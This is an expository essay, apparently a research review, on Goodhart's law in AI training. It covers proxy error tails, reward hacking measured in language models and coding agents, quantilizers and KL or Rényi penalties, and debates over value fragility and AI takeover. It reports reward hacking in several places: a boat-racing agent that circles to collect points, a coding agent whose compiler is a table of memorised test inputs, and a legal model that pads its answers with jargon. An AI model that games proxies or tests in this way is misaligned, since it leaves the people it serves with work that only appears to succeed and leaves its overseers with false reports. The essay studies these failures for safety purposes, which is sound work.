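Kwa and colleagues looked at the scores that two real reward models gave to large samples of text. The distributions looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are light-tailed too, although searching the most extreme texts is impossible. If such errors were independent of an answer's true quality, optimizing against the models should keep improving the answers. Other researchers had found that the answers eventually get worse, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the features that make a reward model overrate an answer also tend to make the answer bad.

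Maier, Maier and David (2025) go further in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, arguing that the strong form of Goodhart's law is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. One reason they give is that nobody can write down the true objective for such a system, so nobody can know the tail of the error or locate in advance the point where optimization starts to do harm. Not knowing the tail doesn't by itself make a heavy tail likely, but they also give a better reason, which is that the error can grow in any of the many directions that the proxy leaves unconstrained.

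### Corners and angles

True value can also rise and then fall in small problems where every error is bounded. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain how in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. Total reward is then a weighted sum of these frequencies. The achievable frequencies form a *polytope*, a solid with flat faces and corners, usually in many dimensions. A weighted sum always reaches its maximum at a corner, so strong optimization pushes the system towards one.

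The distance between two reward functions can be measured as the angle between them, after removing differences that can't affect how policies compare. At 0° the functions rank all policies identically, and at 180° they rank them in opposite orders.

Two dimensions are enough to show the effect. Suppose a system has six hours to spend on x and y. Each unit of x takes two hours, and each unit of y takes one. The true objective is x and the proxy is x + y, so they are 45° apart. The system starts with one unit of each and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. It increases both equally until it has two units of each and no time left. From then on, it can raise the proxy only by giving up x, gaining two units of y for each unit of x it loses. It ends with six units of y and no x, so the true value has risen from 1 to 2 and then fallen to 0.

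With x + 0.4y as the proxy, the angle is 22°. Giving up a unit of x now gains only 0.8 from y, so the system goes to the opposite corner, with three units of x and no y, which is the best possible result. The system switches corners when the weight on y is 0.5, at an angle of 27°, so an error in that weight loses no value below 0.5 and all of it above.

This picture also suggests when to stop. Suppose we know that the angle between the proxy and the true objective is at most θ. A step within 90° − θ of the proxy's direction is then within 90° of every possible true objective, so it can't lower any of them. The rule is therefore to stop as soon as the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its steepest possible gain. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this rule prevents any fall in true reward. They also prove that, if the proxy's gains slow down along the path, no other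 stopping point on it has a better worst case.

In the example with the 45° proxy, the rule stops the system at two units of each, before it does any harm. With the 22° proxy, the rule stops the system at 2.25 units of x, though it would have reached 3 by continuing.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds such as grids and trees, using proxies that blended the true reward with another random reward. Across 30,400 data points, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The 19.3% depends on how they chose the worlds and blended the rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often trained systems would fail. But the results show that the effect can occur without a specially constructed spike or an unlimited range of errors.

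Wentworth objected that this mathematics misses the main problem because it assumes the proxy is approximately right. A stopping rule that relied on a small angle would not have helped once people were breeding snakes for the payment.

A coauthor replied that the difference lies in how you measure distance. The angle gives every state and action equal weight, while people judge a proxy by the situations they have seen, so two reward functions can look close in those situations and be far apart by the angle. The coauthor thought the results would be most useful for training methods that can estimate the angle as they go. Another reader found equal weights odd for the opposite reason, since two functions could agree on very many states that never occur and disagree on the few that do.

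Wentworth's objection seems right about the usual examples of Goodhart's law. The geometry explains what a system does with a proxy at a given angle, but a developer still needs a way to know the angle.

### Does the margin for error shrink?

A weak optimizer with a flawed proxy may do a lot of good as a side effect, like an employer who cares only about output but looks after the staff's health. A stronger optimizer finds ways to score well on the proxy without producing the good things the proxy omits.

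On this view, the tolerable margin of error shrinks as capability grows. In the growing-set example, the proxy's error did no harm until the feasible set passed a certain size. The best-of-n model shows how fast the margin shrinks. To keep the chance of drawing any hugely overrated outcome to at most 1%, a system that examines 100 outcomes needs a proxy that hugely overrates no more than about one outcome in 10,000. If the system examines a million outcomes, the limit is one in 100 million.

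Proxies may improve as well, because more capable systems are better at learning what people want. Safety then seems to depend on whether proxies become accurate faster than the required accuracy rises, and nobody knows whether they will. Markets might provide some evidence, since they optimize for proxies such as sales, reviews and profit. If they already produce goods very different from the ones buyers would choose with full information, the margin for error is probably narrow.

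The margin needn't shrink forever, though. In Breakout, an Atari game where a paddle bounces a ball to knock out bricks, training a system to maximize its score produces superhuman play. The score is a slightly wrong measure, because bricks further back earn more points and the system goes for them even when a person would rather clear the screen quickly. But the system can only move a paddle, and it can't get a very high score that way without playing well, so optimization can reach the maximum without finding anything perverse.

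A system can exploit errors in its objective even in a limited world. Maier and colleagues cite a system that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, by circling endlessly to collect points instead of finishing the race. The game is small and closed, but it happened to contain a bad way to get a high score. Being sure that no such way exists is much harder for systems that act in the real world.

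### Measurements on language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the best-known experiments on this question in 2022. Asking people to rate millions of answers would be too expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people and trained proxy reward models to imitate it. They measured optimization strength by *KL divergence*, or how far the optimized system's choices have moved from the original model's. When the system picks whichever of n answers the proxy scores highest, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. The gold reward first rose with the square root of the divergence and then declined, as Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) recount in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Karwowski and colleagues report that the decline was less pronounced for larger proxies and for proxies with more training data.

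Aouad and colleagues asked how much optimization a given amount of data can support. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of answers, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. For each proxy they found the n, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold reward. This peak rose roughly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, and the pattern held for all three sizes of proxy. (For the smallest one, ln M fitted almost as well.)

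Their theory treats the true rewards of answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The average improvement over the original model is then at most

σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the limit on KL divergence and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm of the data, this limit stops rising. Since K is roughly ln n for large n, the data has to grow about as fast as the number of answers the system searches. The tolerable error rate in the best-of-n model shrank in the same proportion.

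More data helps, as Grace expects, but slowly. If every answer is relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by 37%. These experiments also measure agreement with another reward model, the gold model, so they can't detect mistakes it shares with the models trained to imitate it.

Tasks with checkable answers avoid that weakness. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a reward model picked the best of n answers to grade-school maths problems. As n increased, accuracy rose and then fell. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that in robot control, the chosen action was more likely to have an overestimated score as n increased.

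True quality can also get worse very early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracks a legal-reasoning model trained on a proxy reward. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. KL divergence was still below 0.01, so the model had hardly changed by the usual measure. In a separate comparison on 320 questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only 4 that it had previously got wrong. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

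*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four ways true reward can change as optimization gets stronger: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. Under the paper's conditions, true reward changes direction at most once, so anyone who can measure it can find the best strength fairly easily. This partly answers Maier and colleagues, but only for tasks where true reward can be measured and mistakes made along the way are tolerable. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculations for log-normal errors suggest that true value can also change direction more than once, rising, falling and rising again, though they warn that the numbers may be unreliable.

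The effect of stronger optimization depends on where the proxy is wrong. In *Chasing the Tail*, a proxy that reversed the order of the very best answers gave acceptable results under light optimization, but the results collapsed as optimization got stronger.

Coding agents provide a test closer to how people now use AI. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) built *SpecBench*, a set of 30 programming tasks ranging from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. An agent can see tests of individual features and keep revising its program until it passes them. Hidden tests then check whether the same features work together, as the written specification requires. The gap between the two pass rates measures how far the visible tests overstate the program's quality.

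Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gaps differed widely. The largest gap was 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference solution had under 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points on tasks whose solution had over 25,000. One agent's compiler was a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs. Most failures were less blatant, with features that worked separately but not together. Some of these may reflect a lack of ability more than exploitation of the tests.

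More capable models had smaller gaps, which favours the continuity argument, since they seem to understand the intent behind the specification better. But giving an agent more rounds of search didn't reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst gaps grew. More capable models usually both understand the task better and search more widely, and in these experiments the two had different effects on how well the visible tests reflected the program's real quality.

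## Limiting optimization so that small errors stay cheap

A defender of the continuity argument can reply that nobody has to build a system that searches for the highest score. One alternative is to stop optimizing early, but the stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues works only if somebody knows the angle between the proxy and the true objective. Other methods keep the system near a base distribution, such as the plans people normally make. When the average error is small, these methods can provide a guarantee about what the system does.

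### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantilizer* as an alternative to a maximizer. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes, a quantilizer ranks the plans in a base distribution by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer.

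Let p(a) be the probability of plan a in the base distribution, and let c(a) ≥ 0 be the harm from plan a that the proxy misses.

1. The quantilizer picks each plan it keeps with probability p(a)/q. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before.
2. Its expected harm is the sum of c(a) times these probabilities, so it is at most 1/q times the expected harm of the base distribution.

Suppose one base plan in a million is disastrous. With q = 0.01, the chance of disaster is at most 1 in 10,000. With q = 0.000001, the bound is 1 and guarantees nothing, because every plan in the top millionth could be disastrous.

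No other method with the same guarantee gets a higher expected proxy score. A method that made any plan more than 1/q times as likely would break the guarantee if all the harm came from that plan. Every method that keeps the guarantee must therefore stay within this cap for each plan, and giving the top-scoring plans as much probability as the cap allows produces the highest expected proxy score.

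Drawing n plans and keeping the highest-rated one is a rough substitute, since it makes no plan more than n times as likely as in a single draw. This is why the proxy with rare, extreme errors did well at 100 draws in the best-of-n example. It hugely overrated one outcome in 1,000, so the chance of selecting one of those outcomes from 100 draws was at most 10%.

### Choosing q from the average error

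Let k be the average amount by which the proxy overrates plans in the base distribution, counting underrated plans as zero. The quantilizer's expected true value is then at least its expected proxy score minus k/q. A smaller q raises the proxy score but also raises the possible error, so the best q depends on k.

Suppose true values lie between 0 and 1, and the proxy scores of base plans are spread evenly over the same range. The top fraction q has an average score of 1 − q/2, so the guaranteed value is 1 − q/2 − k/q. This is highest at q = √(2k), where it equals 1 − √(2k).

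| Average overrating (k) | Best q | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| 0.00005 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

This is a continuity result for average error, because the guaranteed value approaches 1, the top of the scale, as k shrinks to zero. A maximizer has no such guarantee. In the one-dimensional world with a thin spike at the worst state, it always gets a true value of 0, while a quantilizer with q = 0.1 lands in the spike about 0.1% of the time and gets an average of 0.95. The result is still weaker than the 2ε bound, because reducing the possible loss tenfold requires reducing the error a hundredfold.

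The guarantee also covers errors caused by mistaken ratings. In the warehouse example, one recorded case in 1,000 had a photograph that hid empty shelves, and people rated it highly. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that uses the recorded cases as its base would choose the photograph at most 1% of the time, even though the mistake can't be detected from the ratings. But developers who estimated k from those ratings would get zero and might conclude that any q, however small, was safe.

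### When the guarantee isn't enough

The bound covers only harm, so it can mislead if ordinary plans also have large unseen benefits. Suppose half of the base plans do 100 units of unseen good and the other half do 100 units of unseen harm. Imitating the base distribution has an average effect of zero. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 might keep only the harmful half and do 100 units of harm every time. The bound allows this because the base plans' average harm, ignoring their benefits, is 50, and a quantilizer with q = 0.5 can do up to twice that. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

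MIRI also warns that quantilizing each of n decisions separately can make a particular sequence of choices up to 1/qⁿ times as likely. With q = 0.1, six decisions can be enough to make a one-in-a-million sequence certain. The original 1/q bound still holds if the total harm is the sum of the harms from each decision. But suppose a trading system buys or sells one share every minute, and another computer records the choices as ones and zeros and eventually runs them as a program. Each trade is ordinary, so the harm depends entirely on the pattern of trades and can't be calculated by adding up the harm from each one.

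Quantilizing the whole sequence restores the bound but loses most of the benefit. Suppose a plan consists of 100 independent decisions, each with a normally distributed score. Picking from the top tenth of options at every decision raises the average score by 1.75 standard deviations per decision, compared with only 0.18 when picking from the top tenth of whole plans.

A system that settles for good plans might build a maximizer, since that is often an effective way to get a high score. MIRI argues that a quantilizer avoids this if handing decisions to a maximizer is very unlikely under its base distribution. More exactly, the probability that a quantilizer does this is at most 1/q times the probability under the base distribution, which is reassuring only if people almost never do it.

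Training a quantilizer is also a practical obstacle. In a discussion of risk-averse AI in Forethought's newsletter, one contributor called quantilizers a cool idea but thought that how to train one was an open problem. Drawing a thousand plans and scoring them is easy, but when q is very small, the system has to search for good plans, and developers then need a way to make sure the search respects the cap.

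### What a KL penalty limits

Developers usually base the penalty for moving away from the original model, or *reference model*, on KL divergence. The divergence of a new distribution P from a reference Q is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

the average logarithm of how many times likelier the new model makes each of its outputs. If each unit of divergence costs 1/β, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each output by e^(βV(x)) and rescales, as in the railway example. A larger β means a weaker penalty.

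Dandapanthula and colleagues use a simple model to show how this can fail. Good outputs have a true value and a proxy score of 0. Bad outputs have a true value of −1 but a positive proxy score. If that score is 1 and the reference model produces a bad output once in 1,000 tries, the proxy's average error is only 0.002.

| β | Chance of a bad output | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
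| 2 | 0.7% | 0.008 |
| 5 | 13% | 0.51 |
| 10 | 96% | 6.4 |

The penalty delays the failure, and developers can delay it further by correcting the proxy on the outputs that optimization makes more likely. But a limit on KL divergence only weakly limits the chance of any particular disaster. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which analyses training against automatic checkers, notes that a KL limit implies a small chance of exploiting the checker when the limit is small and the reference model is itself unlikely to exploit it.

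How small they need to be depends on how the penalty treats large changes in probability. *Rényi divergence* is a family of measures that includes KL divergence as a limiting case, at order 1. KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of the ratio P(x)/Q(x). Order 2 is the logarithm of the average ratio, so large ratios count for more. Infinite order is the logarithm of the largest ratio, which a quantilizer caps. Suppose the reference model causes a disaster once in a million tries, and developers limit the divergence to 1.

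| Measure of divergence | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| KL | 9.5% |
| Rényi, order 2 | 0.13% |
| Rényi, infinite order (a quantilizer with q = 0.37) | 0.0003% |

These are worst cases, and a KL penalty might do much better in practice. But someone who wants a guarantee against rare disasters should cap the ratio itself.

### KL penalties and heavy-tailed reward

A limit on KL divergence is weakest when the proxy reward has a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reference model's proxy reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target on average while staying within the limit. The policy behaves like the reference model almost all the time and very occasionally produces an output with an enormous proxy reward.

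Suppose the chance that a reference output gets a reward above t is 1/t³. Rewards above t then average 1.5t. A policy that produces outputs with such rewards with probability 10/t therefore gains about 15 in average reward, whatever t is.

| Reward threshold (t) | How often the policy exceeds it | KL divergence | Rényi divergence, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 11.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 16.1 |
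| 10 million | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 20.7 |

As t rises, the same gain requires less and less KL divergence. Replacing the 10 with any larger number increases the gain, and raising t further makes the divergence small again.

If the error is heavy-tailed and true value is light-tailed, the policy's average true value stays close to the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average of a light-tailed quantity can't change much when the KL divergence is small. They call unlimited proxy reward with no gain in true value *catastrophic Goodhart*.

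The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training might find different ones. Kwa and colleagues think divergence and reward would more likely both grow without limit, which could still produce high true value. They worry more about training with a fixed limit on divergence. Once the proxy reward is enormous, a policy gains more by using its limited divergence to make its rare exploits more extreme than by using it to improve its ordinary answers.

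The penalty can work well when tails are light. Expected true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens if true value and error are independent and light-tailed, true value has no upper limit, and the proxy reward has a continuous distribution. This is the penalized version of the favourable theorem about selecting high scores, and it depends on the same doubtful assumption of independence.

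Kwa and colleagues also tested whether the catastrophic trick would work on two open reward models. Besides sampling text, they searched for token sequences that the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, scored as highly as possible. The best sequence they found was so improbable that a chatbot using it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the original model, about the same as from picking the best of 1.7 million answers. The average reward would rise by less than 0.03. This exploit therefore gains very little reward for such a large divergence, although a better search might find a more efficient one.

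They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on human feedback currently works as well as it does. They also expect that future rewards could have heavier tails, since many real-world quantities have heavy tails. Developers can prevent the catastrophic case by limiting how large the reward can get, but this can also make the reward less accurate. For example, if a trading system's reward is its profit, cutting off extreme values removes the incentive to avoid enormous losses.

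### Stronger penalties and better proxies

In the heavy-tailed example, the order-2 Rényi divergence rises as the policy's exploits become rarer and more extreme, so a limit on it would rule out the trick. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a limit on Rényi divergence of any order above 1 limits the gain in proxy reward. The theorem covers many heavy tails but not power laws like 1/t³. For those, a limit at order 2 still limits the gain if the reward has a finite variance, as it does in this example.

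Zhang and colleagues tested this on a small language model. The proxy rewards looked light-tailed, so the researchers made the tails heavier by raising each reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign. This exaggerates differences between answers without changing their order. They then scored the results with a stronger reward model that was not used in training. As the trained model moved away from the original, these scores rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but typically rose and then levelled off with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10.

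The theorem limits how far the proxy reward can rise, which doesn't ensure that true value rises too. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) goes further by proving that a related penalty, based on *chi-squared divergence*, can guarantee an improvement in true reward. (Chi-squared divergence is the average ratio P(x)/Q(x) minus 1, so it rises and falls with the order-2 Rényi divergence.)

Limited optimization of an imperfect proxy can still raise true value if the two are positively correlated. Suppose true value U and proxy score V each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the base distribution, with correlation r. Under a tight enough limit on chi-squared divergence from that distribution, the policy that maximizes expected proxy score multiplies the probability of each outcome by 1 + λV for some small λ. Expected proxy score then rises by λ, and expected true value rises by λr. With r = 0.5 and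 λ = 0.3, true value rises by 0.15 standard deviations, however the errors are distributed, as long as their variance is finite. The formula stops applying when λ is so large that 1 + λV would be negative for some outcome, so the guarantee doesn't automatically extend to strong optimization.

The paper penalizes changes in how often the system visits each state, because small changes in its actions can lead to very different states. In the paper's benchmark tests, this method produced higher true reward than penalizing changes in the actions. The results also depended less on the strength of the penalty with the chi-squared version than with the KL version.

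All these penalties make the result depend on the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that a divergence penalty achieves nearly the best true reward only if the reference policy or the proxy is good enough. Weakening the penalty gives the system more room to improve on a poor reference, but also more room to exploit the proxy.

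Some researchers therefore prefer to make the proxy safer to optimize. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) does this by scoring unfamiliar outcomes low. In its experiments, an ordinary reward model led to poor results without a KL penalty, but the pessimistic model did not need one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a KL penalty also limits how much the system can learn, and instead steers training towards policies for which the proxy is likely to stay accurate. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* cautions that penalizing gradients controls how sensitive the reward is to small changes in the policy, not whether the reward is correct. The theory linking the two needs further assumptions, including that true reward changes gradually.

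### Will people build systems that hold back?

Grace thinks economic incentives may favour systems that fall well short of maximizing. She describes a spectrum from a thermostat, through one that cleverly controls the windows, to one that builds a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees. What she calls *weak pseudo-agents* fall somewhere in between. They make some outcome much more likely without looking for strange new ways to achieve it. For example, a household robot could tidy reliably using a huge collection of reflexes, and nothing in its design would push it to become more of a maximizer.

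Her economic argument starts from value fragility, the idea that strongly optimizing a slightly wrong objective tends to produce terrible results. If this is true, users who can't specify exactly what they want will also see smaller versions of the problem, and they will prefer systems that optimize less. She adds that employers often prefer people who predictably follow rules to those who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

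Grace accepts that the market would probably still produce more goal-directed systems than is best for society, because some of the side effects fall on other people. In the quantilizer example with k = 0.005, the best q was 0.1, which allowed an expected harm of up to 0.05. A company that bore only a tenth of the harm and planned for the worst case would choose a q of about 0.03, which roughly triples the harm the bound allows. This extra harm matters, but the company would still stop far short of maximizing.

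Jenner and Treutlein reply that the danger depends on how difficult the objective is. They agree that a system can drive a car from one place to another without being dangerous. But a system that reliably achieves something humanity as a whole currently can't must, almost by definition, find new ways to do it. They expect many of those ways to include acquiring resources or manipulating people. Competition also makes objectives harder. A system that places advertisements well might be enough to win an election, but not necessarily once the other side has one too.

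Methods based on past behaviour have a serious problem, because the cap that limits disasters also limits successes. Suppose one base plan in 1,000 achieves the goal, and one in a million is a disaster that the proxy scores just as highly. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 almost always succeeds, and its chance of disaster is at most 0.1%. If only one base plan in a billion achieves the goal, the same quantilizer succeeds at most once in a million tries. A q small enough to make success likely would give no protection against the disaster.

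A defender of Grace's position could answer that an unprecedented result doesn't always require an unusual plan. A team developing the first vaccine for a disease may use methods that hundreds of other teams have used. A system that imitated good researchers but worked much faster could get unprecedented results without searching for plans those researchers would find bizarre. I find this convincing for problems that mainly need more time and labour, but less so for contests against an opponent who optimizes harder.

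Even for the first kind of problem, the quantilizer's guarantee may not hold over a long project, because improving each of the project's many choices separately can make a harmful combination vastly more likely than it was among people's own projects. As the work proceeds, developers could add new plans to the base distribution once people have seen how they turn out. The system could then move gradually beyond past behaviour, as it can with regular updates to the proxy, but only as fast as people can correctly judge the new plans.

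## Differences between people as a test of how much error is tolerable

Anyone who limits a system's optimization still has to decide how much error in its objective is tolerable. Grace suggests using the differences between people as a guide. People's values differ, and would probably still differ somewhat after unlimited reflection, so "human values" are a region in the space of possible values, not a single point. If an AI's values fall inside that region, a future it shapes should be no worse for you, on average, than one shaped by some other person.

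One person's values may also span a range. Grace thinks someone who reflected at length could end up with different values depending on arbitrary details of how the reflection went. An AI that got your values slightly wrong might then have exactly the values you would have reached by reflecting differently.

### A rough size for "small"

In the model where joy and satisfaction multiply together, suppose Ann gives joy a weight of 0.4 and Ben gives it 0.6. If Ben divides the resources as he likes, Ann gets 92% of the best value she could have had. If she finds that acceptable, she should accept any AI that gives joy a weight between about 0.22 and 0.6, because none of them would leave her worse off than Ben does.

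Grace expects training to do at least this well. If people learn many of their values from examples, upbringing and training produce similar errors, and the variation between people shows roughly how large those errors are. She thinks developers could probably make training more accurate than upbringing if they cared to.

But comparing people helps us judge how much error is tolerable only for the kinds of error that resemble differences between people. If Ann and Ben care equally about novelty, we can't learn from comparing them what they would lose if an AI undervalued it. Grace acknowledges in a footnote that the tolerable distance may vary with direction and could be zero in some directions.

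Grace also describes a larger region of values where incentives can keep behavior acceptable. Particularly evil people mostly avoid doing anything too objectionable because it isn't in their interest. She expects this region to be smaller for more capable agents. An AI with values outside the human region might therefore be tolerable, but only while others can reward or punish it.

### What you would have had otherwise

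An outcome "no worse than somebody else's ideal future" may still be bad, because that person's ideal could be terrible. Grace grants that an AI inside the human region could still leave you much worse off, but only if a future that followed your values would be vastly better than one that followed another person's, and you lost a share of the future that you would otherwise have had.

Suppose a future that follows your values entirely is worth 1 to you, and one that follows somebody else's is worth v. Suppose also that value adds up across resources, and that without the AI, people who share your values would control 1% of all resources. The AI instead takes all the resources and uses them to pursue the other person's values.

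| Worth of the other ideal (v) | Future without the AI | Future with the AI | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.5 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.109 | 0.1 | 8% |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.001 | 91% |

The loss is large only when v is well below the share you would have had. Grace doesn't find it obvious that v is that low, and adds that if it is, you should worry about more general problems than AI. In the last row, for example, the future would have lost 99% of its possible value anyway, because other people controlled most of it.

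### Fragility between any two agents

In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how low v might be. He considers a general form of the fragility thesis, which holds that if any two agents' values still differ slightly after reflection, a future optimized very intensely for one will be worth little to the other.

The usual argument for this is that the best outcomes under two similar objectives differ more as the feasible set grows, until the best outcome under one is worth no more under the other than a random arrangement of matter. This argument applies to people as well as machines, and Carlsmith asks of it, "how many human hearts did it condemn along the way?"

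He gives the example of classical utilitarians, who want to maximize happiness minus suffering, and negative utilitarians, who want only to minimize suffering. The two groups often think alike and even read the same blogs. Suppose they have to choose among these options.

| Option | Happiness | Suffering | Classical score | Negative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave things as they are | 100 | 40 | 60 | −40 |
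| Cure a painful disease | 105 | 30 | 75 | −30 |
| Create a vast, happy civilization | 1,000,000 | 100 | 999,900 | −100 |
| Painlessly end all life | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only the first two options are feasible, both utilitarians choose the cure, and they could work together for years without a serious disagreement. Once all four are feasible, the classical utilitarian chooses the vast civilization, the negative utilitarian chooses to end all life, and each regards the other's choice as the worst of the four.

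Grace could answer that this difference isn't slight, because the negative utilitarian's objective entirely omits happiness, which classical utilitarians value. Another of Carlsmith's examples is harder to dismiss. Classical utilitarians who disagree slightly about which experience is the most pleasant might each regard a universe full of the other's favourite as nearly worthless. Whether they would depends on how quickly value falls as experiences become less like the ideal one, which the example doesn't specify.

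Some of Carlsmith's friends also endorse futures that Yudkowsky uses as examples of ruin, such as one perfect experience repeated forever. So the region of human values includes some of the omissions Yudkowsky considers fatal. An AI could have values inside Grace's region and still bring about a future most people would hate.

Carlsmith doesn't conclude that people should regard each other as threats of this kind. He thinks a great many people would do far better with total power than an AI that filled the universe with paperclips, the standard example of a worthless goal. But he points out that the unqualified argument implies you couldn't trust anybody else with the future, or even yourself next year, since a book or a love affair might change your values slightly. Most people would take that as a sign that the argument is missing something.

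Others accept part of the conclusion. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* (2024), which Grace wrote with Nathan Young and Josh Hart, treats the differences between people as a danger in themselves. A utilitarian and a Christian may both work to reduce poverty today. With much more power, the utilitarian might replace people with efficient systems for producing pleasure, while the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each would see the other's future as a radical loss, so an AI that faithfully served one of them could be a catastrophe for the other.

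### Would reflection bring people together?

The page on variance gives the counterargument that people might substantially agree about good outcomes after extensive reflection. Whether they would agree is a separate question from whether value is fragile. People could converge on the same values even if any slight departure from them would be ruinous, or they could disagree forever while each found the others' ideal futures very good. Your neighbour's ideal future is nearly worthless to you only if reflection leaves you with different values and value is fragile.

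Carlsmith's best guess is that small variations on a single person would often converge. He also wouldn't be surprised if the futures that various other people would choose after reflection turned out to be pretty great by his own standards. But he calls robust convergence among people in general a convenient hypothesis that needs a defence. Soares expects the first advanced AIs to be a mess of conflicting impulses and to resolve them in ways that depend on small details, and Carlsmith observes that human minds look much like that too.

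Convergence would be good for relations between people, but it would undermine Grace's calibration. If everyone ended up with the same values, the region would shrink to a point, and we could not use people's tolerance for each other to judge how much permanent error is acceptable. She could still hope that an AI that started close to human values would converge on the same point, but that is a further assumption about how AIs reflect.

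### Values that can coexist

The general fragility thesis has clear exceptions. An agent that wants at least one paperclip would be satisfied with a universe optimized by a paperclip maximizer, although the maximizer would be very dissatisfied with a universe that contained only one paperclip.

An agent's values may need only modest resources to satisfy. Suppose you could get 99% of what you want from a millionth of the available resources. Another agent could use the rest for its own purposes and still leave you nearly satisfied, as long as it cared enough about what you value to spend that millionth on it. If value instead grows in proportion to resources, that millionth gets you only a millionth of what you could have had.

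Concern for others' values doesn't help if the agent's other goals always outweigh it, or if the agent misunderstands what you want. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue the second point in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that giving an AI some human values is different from giving it all of them at a low weight. An AI that cared slightly about "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish, including somebody's wish for humanity's destruction. It might decide that nearly all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematodes. Or it might preserve humans but alter them to suit its other preferences, much as people might edit agonizing parasites out of nature.

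They offer these examples to illustrate how many ways there are to care a little, not as predictions. The wish example seems the weakest, because a system with a good model of human preferences would know that people don't want this. Alteration is harder to rule out, since it could happen even if the AI understood people perfectly.

Values that focus on avoiding bad things are also less fragile. A negative utilitarian would be content with a universe of paperclips or rocks as long as nothing in it suffered, but this is reassuring only to people who would accept losing all the good things.

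Sharing power may help as well. Carlsmith thinks much of the alarm comes from imagining a single agent with total control of the future. People already live alongside others whose ideal worlds they might dislike, and checks and balances mean they rarely have to live in those worlds. But a balance of power among agents you have nothing in common with may not be much better than a dictatorship. If some agents maximize staples and others thumbtacks, dividing the universe between them still leaves nothing you value. Carlsmith therefore thinks agents with good values need enough power of their own to protect what they value.

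A reader of his essay objected that adding powerful agents with different values doesn't always make your situation worse. Ordinary population growth adds such agents and reduces your share of power, yet a world of 8 billion people is probably no worse for you than one of 800 million. This is a good objection as long as the newcomers trade with you and don't unite against you, conditions the reader acknowledged. It is less reassuring if Yudkowsky is right that people would eventually have nothing to trade with AIs.

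### Does the argument condemn our descendants?

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that the process that shaped a mind reveals little about what it will want once it has far more power and many more options. It would have been hard to predict from natural selection that people would like ice cream or sex with contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect trained AIs to acquire similarly strange preferences, and to kill everyone while satisfying them.

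The economist Robin Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, objected that this reasoning would apply equally to future people, who will also change through selection and training. If we divide them into a small "us" and a big "them", then by this reasoning "they" will want unpredictable things and kill "us". Hanson answers the reply that AI may change faster by arguing that culture also changes values quickly, and that clock time matters less than how many events the creatures involved experience. He also doubts that people's desires are much less pliable than an AI's, or that all influence has to happen early. People might instead have a long period in which to respond to what AIs do and reward the behaviour they like.

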